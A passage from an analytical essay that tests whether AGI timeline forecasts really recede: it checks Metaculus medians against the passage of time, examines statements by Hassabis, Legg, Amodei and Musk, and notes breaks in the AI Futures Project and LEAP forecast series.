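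The quartiles, however, show that encouraging news between February 2025 and October 2026 made the Metaculus median for AGI about three years earlier than it would otherwise have been, even though the date hardly moved. In February 2025, forecasters put 25% of their probability before 10 October 2026. AGI had not arrived by that day, so with no other news, the median should have moved to the date that splits the remaining 75% in half. That date lies between April 2030, the old median, and April 2038, the old upper quartile. A constant hazard between the two puts it in August 2033, and a straight line puts it in April 2034. The median that Metaculus actually showed in October 2026 was November 2030.

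The same calculation explains about half of the 2025 slide, in which the median moved more than three years later between February and late October. In February the crowd's hazard for the near future was about twice as high as its hazard beyond 2030, so the passage of time alone should have moved the median later by roughly two years per year. The other half of the slide must have come from bad news or a change in forecasters.

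Some of the shift could come from a change in forecasters, because about 400 people joined between February 2025 and October 2026. The crowd behind the old quartiles was about a fifth smaller. These figures are therefore good enough to distinguish a three-year shift caused by news from no such shift, but not from a two-year one.

Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which Anthony (2020) posted. The Decoder once reported a crowd forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the crowd had predicted in early 2020. That date has now passed. In December 2024 the median forecast was December 2026, and in October 2025 it was October 2027, two years away both times.

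The crowd became slightly more optimistic over this period, although the unchanged distance to its median makes it look as if it kept pushing the date back to avoid being wrong. In December 2024 it had put 25% of its probability before mid-September 2025, and its quartiles imply that time alone should have moved the median about sixteen months later by October 2025. The median moved only ten months. A year later it was September 2027, only eleven months away.

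### Do company leaders keep AGI a constant distance away?

Critics often say that AI company leaders always describe AGI as the same few years away. Testing this claim requires converting each leader's statements to dates.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has shortened his distance quickly.

| Time of statement | Distance to AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
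| Early 2026 | maybe within five years | by early 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

The midpoint of his range fell from seven and a half years away to two and a half in nineteen months. The passage of time accounts for only about a year and a half of that drop. The rest came from moving the forecast date more than three years earlier. Time passing without AGI cannot justify an earlier date, so the charge doesn't fit him.

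Shane Legg kept a fixed date, giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 in forecasts he made in 2011, 2023 and 2025. Whether he was right to repeat the figure depends partly on how likely he had thought AGI was to arrive in the 2010s. Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes a chart he published in 2009. The probability that AGI has arrived starts near zero in the early 2010s, rises gradually later in the decade and climbs steeply after 2020. This second-hand description suggests that, for most of those years, AGI's absence gave Legg little reason to lower his forecast. If the curve reached 20% by late 2023 and 35% by the end of 2025, for example, the fact that AGI had not arrived would by itself have lowered his 50% to 38% and then 23%. He still needed encouraging news to stay at 50%, but much less than the constant-hazard figures of 19% and 12%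 suggest.

Legg has since raised his forecast. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he now puts the chance above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, he had said 50% by 2028 and that minimal AGI could arrive in roughly two years. If both deadlines are the end of 2027, nearly a year without AGI would have lowered his forecast to 31%, assuming a constant hazard. If "by 2028" included 2028, the forecast would have fallen to 38%, and his new forecast for that later deadline must be at least 65%. The year's news therefore raised his forecast by at least 27 points, rather than the 15 points between 50% and 65%. He is treating that news as three to four times as probable if minimal AGI arrives by the deadline as it would be otherwise.

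The charge has more force against Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI, in the sense of a system that seems like a generally well-educated human if you talk to it for an hour, could come in two or three years. In February 2025 he wrote that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027, again one to three years away. But geniuses who make scientific discoveries are a higher standard than the 2023 one, which the chatbots of 2025 met fairly well. Amodei moved on to a harder milestone as the easier one came near, and anyone who keeps doing this would always be forecasting something about the same number of years away.

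The record is also too short to count much against him. Suppose he had meant the same milestone both times, with a median wait of two and a half years and a constant hazard. The chance of it not arriving between August 2023 and December 2026 would be about 40%. His later forecast also said "possibly" for 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" for 2030, so there are still years left for it to come true.

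Elon Musk fits the charge best. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, he said that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. If he gave each of ten such forecasts an even chance, the probability that all ten would fail was about one in a thousand. On AI, he predicted a system smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and later named the end of 2026 for AGI. That is only one repetition, but it resembles his self-driving forecasts.

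The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed Musk's 2025 prediction, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one came true, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. We should expect a poor score because the Ledger picks the most prominent predictions. These misses suggest that some leaders are overconfident about the near future, but they don't show that any of them keeps postponing the same event by the same amount.

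### Breaks in a series

Even forecasts by the same person may not belong in one series, because the assumptions behind them can change. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier, and it also changed what its forecasts assume. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible.

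Starting to assume no slowdown can move a forecast date a long way without any news. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of an agreement that would delay AGI by decades, and otherwise gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving each year. Her median is six years away. If she starts assuming there will be no agreement, it moves to 4.3 years away. The AI Futures Project's dates moved much less, perhaps because several of its forecasters were already ignoring slowdowns, but readers still can't treat the August dates as a continuation of the earlier series. Publishing the probability of a slowdown alongside the new dates would let readers reconstruct the earlier kind of forecast, which allowed for slowdowns.

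The project also changed how it measures its scenario's accuracy. In April it estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the pace of *AI 2027*, and in August at 70% to 90%. Between those estimates, it dropped some older predictions from the evaluation and started estimating the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Faster progress is probably part of the reason for the higher figure.

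Kokotajlo's own table also mixes forecasts of different events. During 2020 he gave 2050 for HLMI and then 2030 for a "point of no return", so the apparent fall of 20 years compares two different events. His November 2023 answer was about when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs. On a July 2026 podcast that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, his median for the full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028. That is two years earlier than January's "December 2030", but part of the difference is the expected gap between automating AI research and matching top experts at everything.

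Newspapers made a different mistake with the same forecasts. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old most likely date, or mode, with the output of its new model at median settings. The *Washington Post* had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its median is later than its mode, so these comparisons exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo had moved his median later, but by less than the headlines implied.

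The LEAP panel avoids new respondents, but its forecasts could still shift if the wording of a question changes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% for rapid progress. If the institute asks directly for probabilities in a later wave, her answer could fall to nearly zero with no change in her beliefs.

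LEAP's median AGI date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The unconditional median is therefore the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The experts' conditional dates reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which puts 62.5% at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different people, but a series that switched from the conditional date to the unconditional one would show AGI arriving about seven years later.
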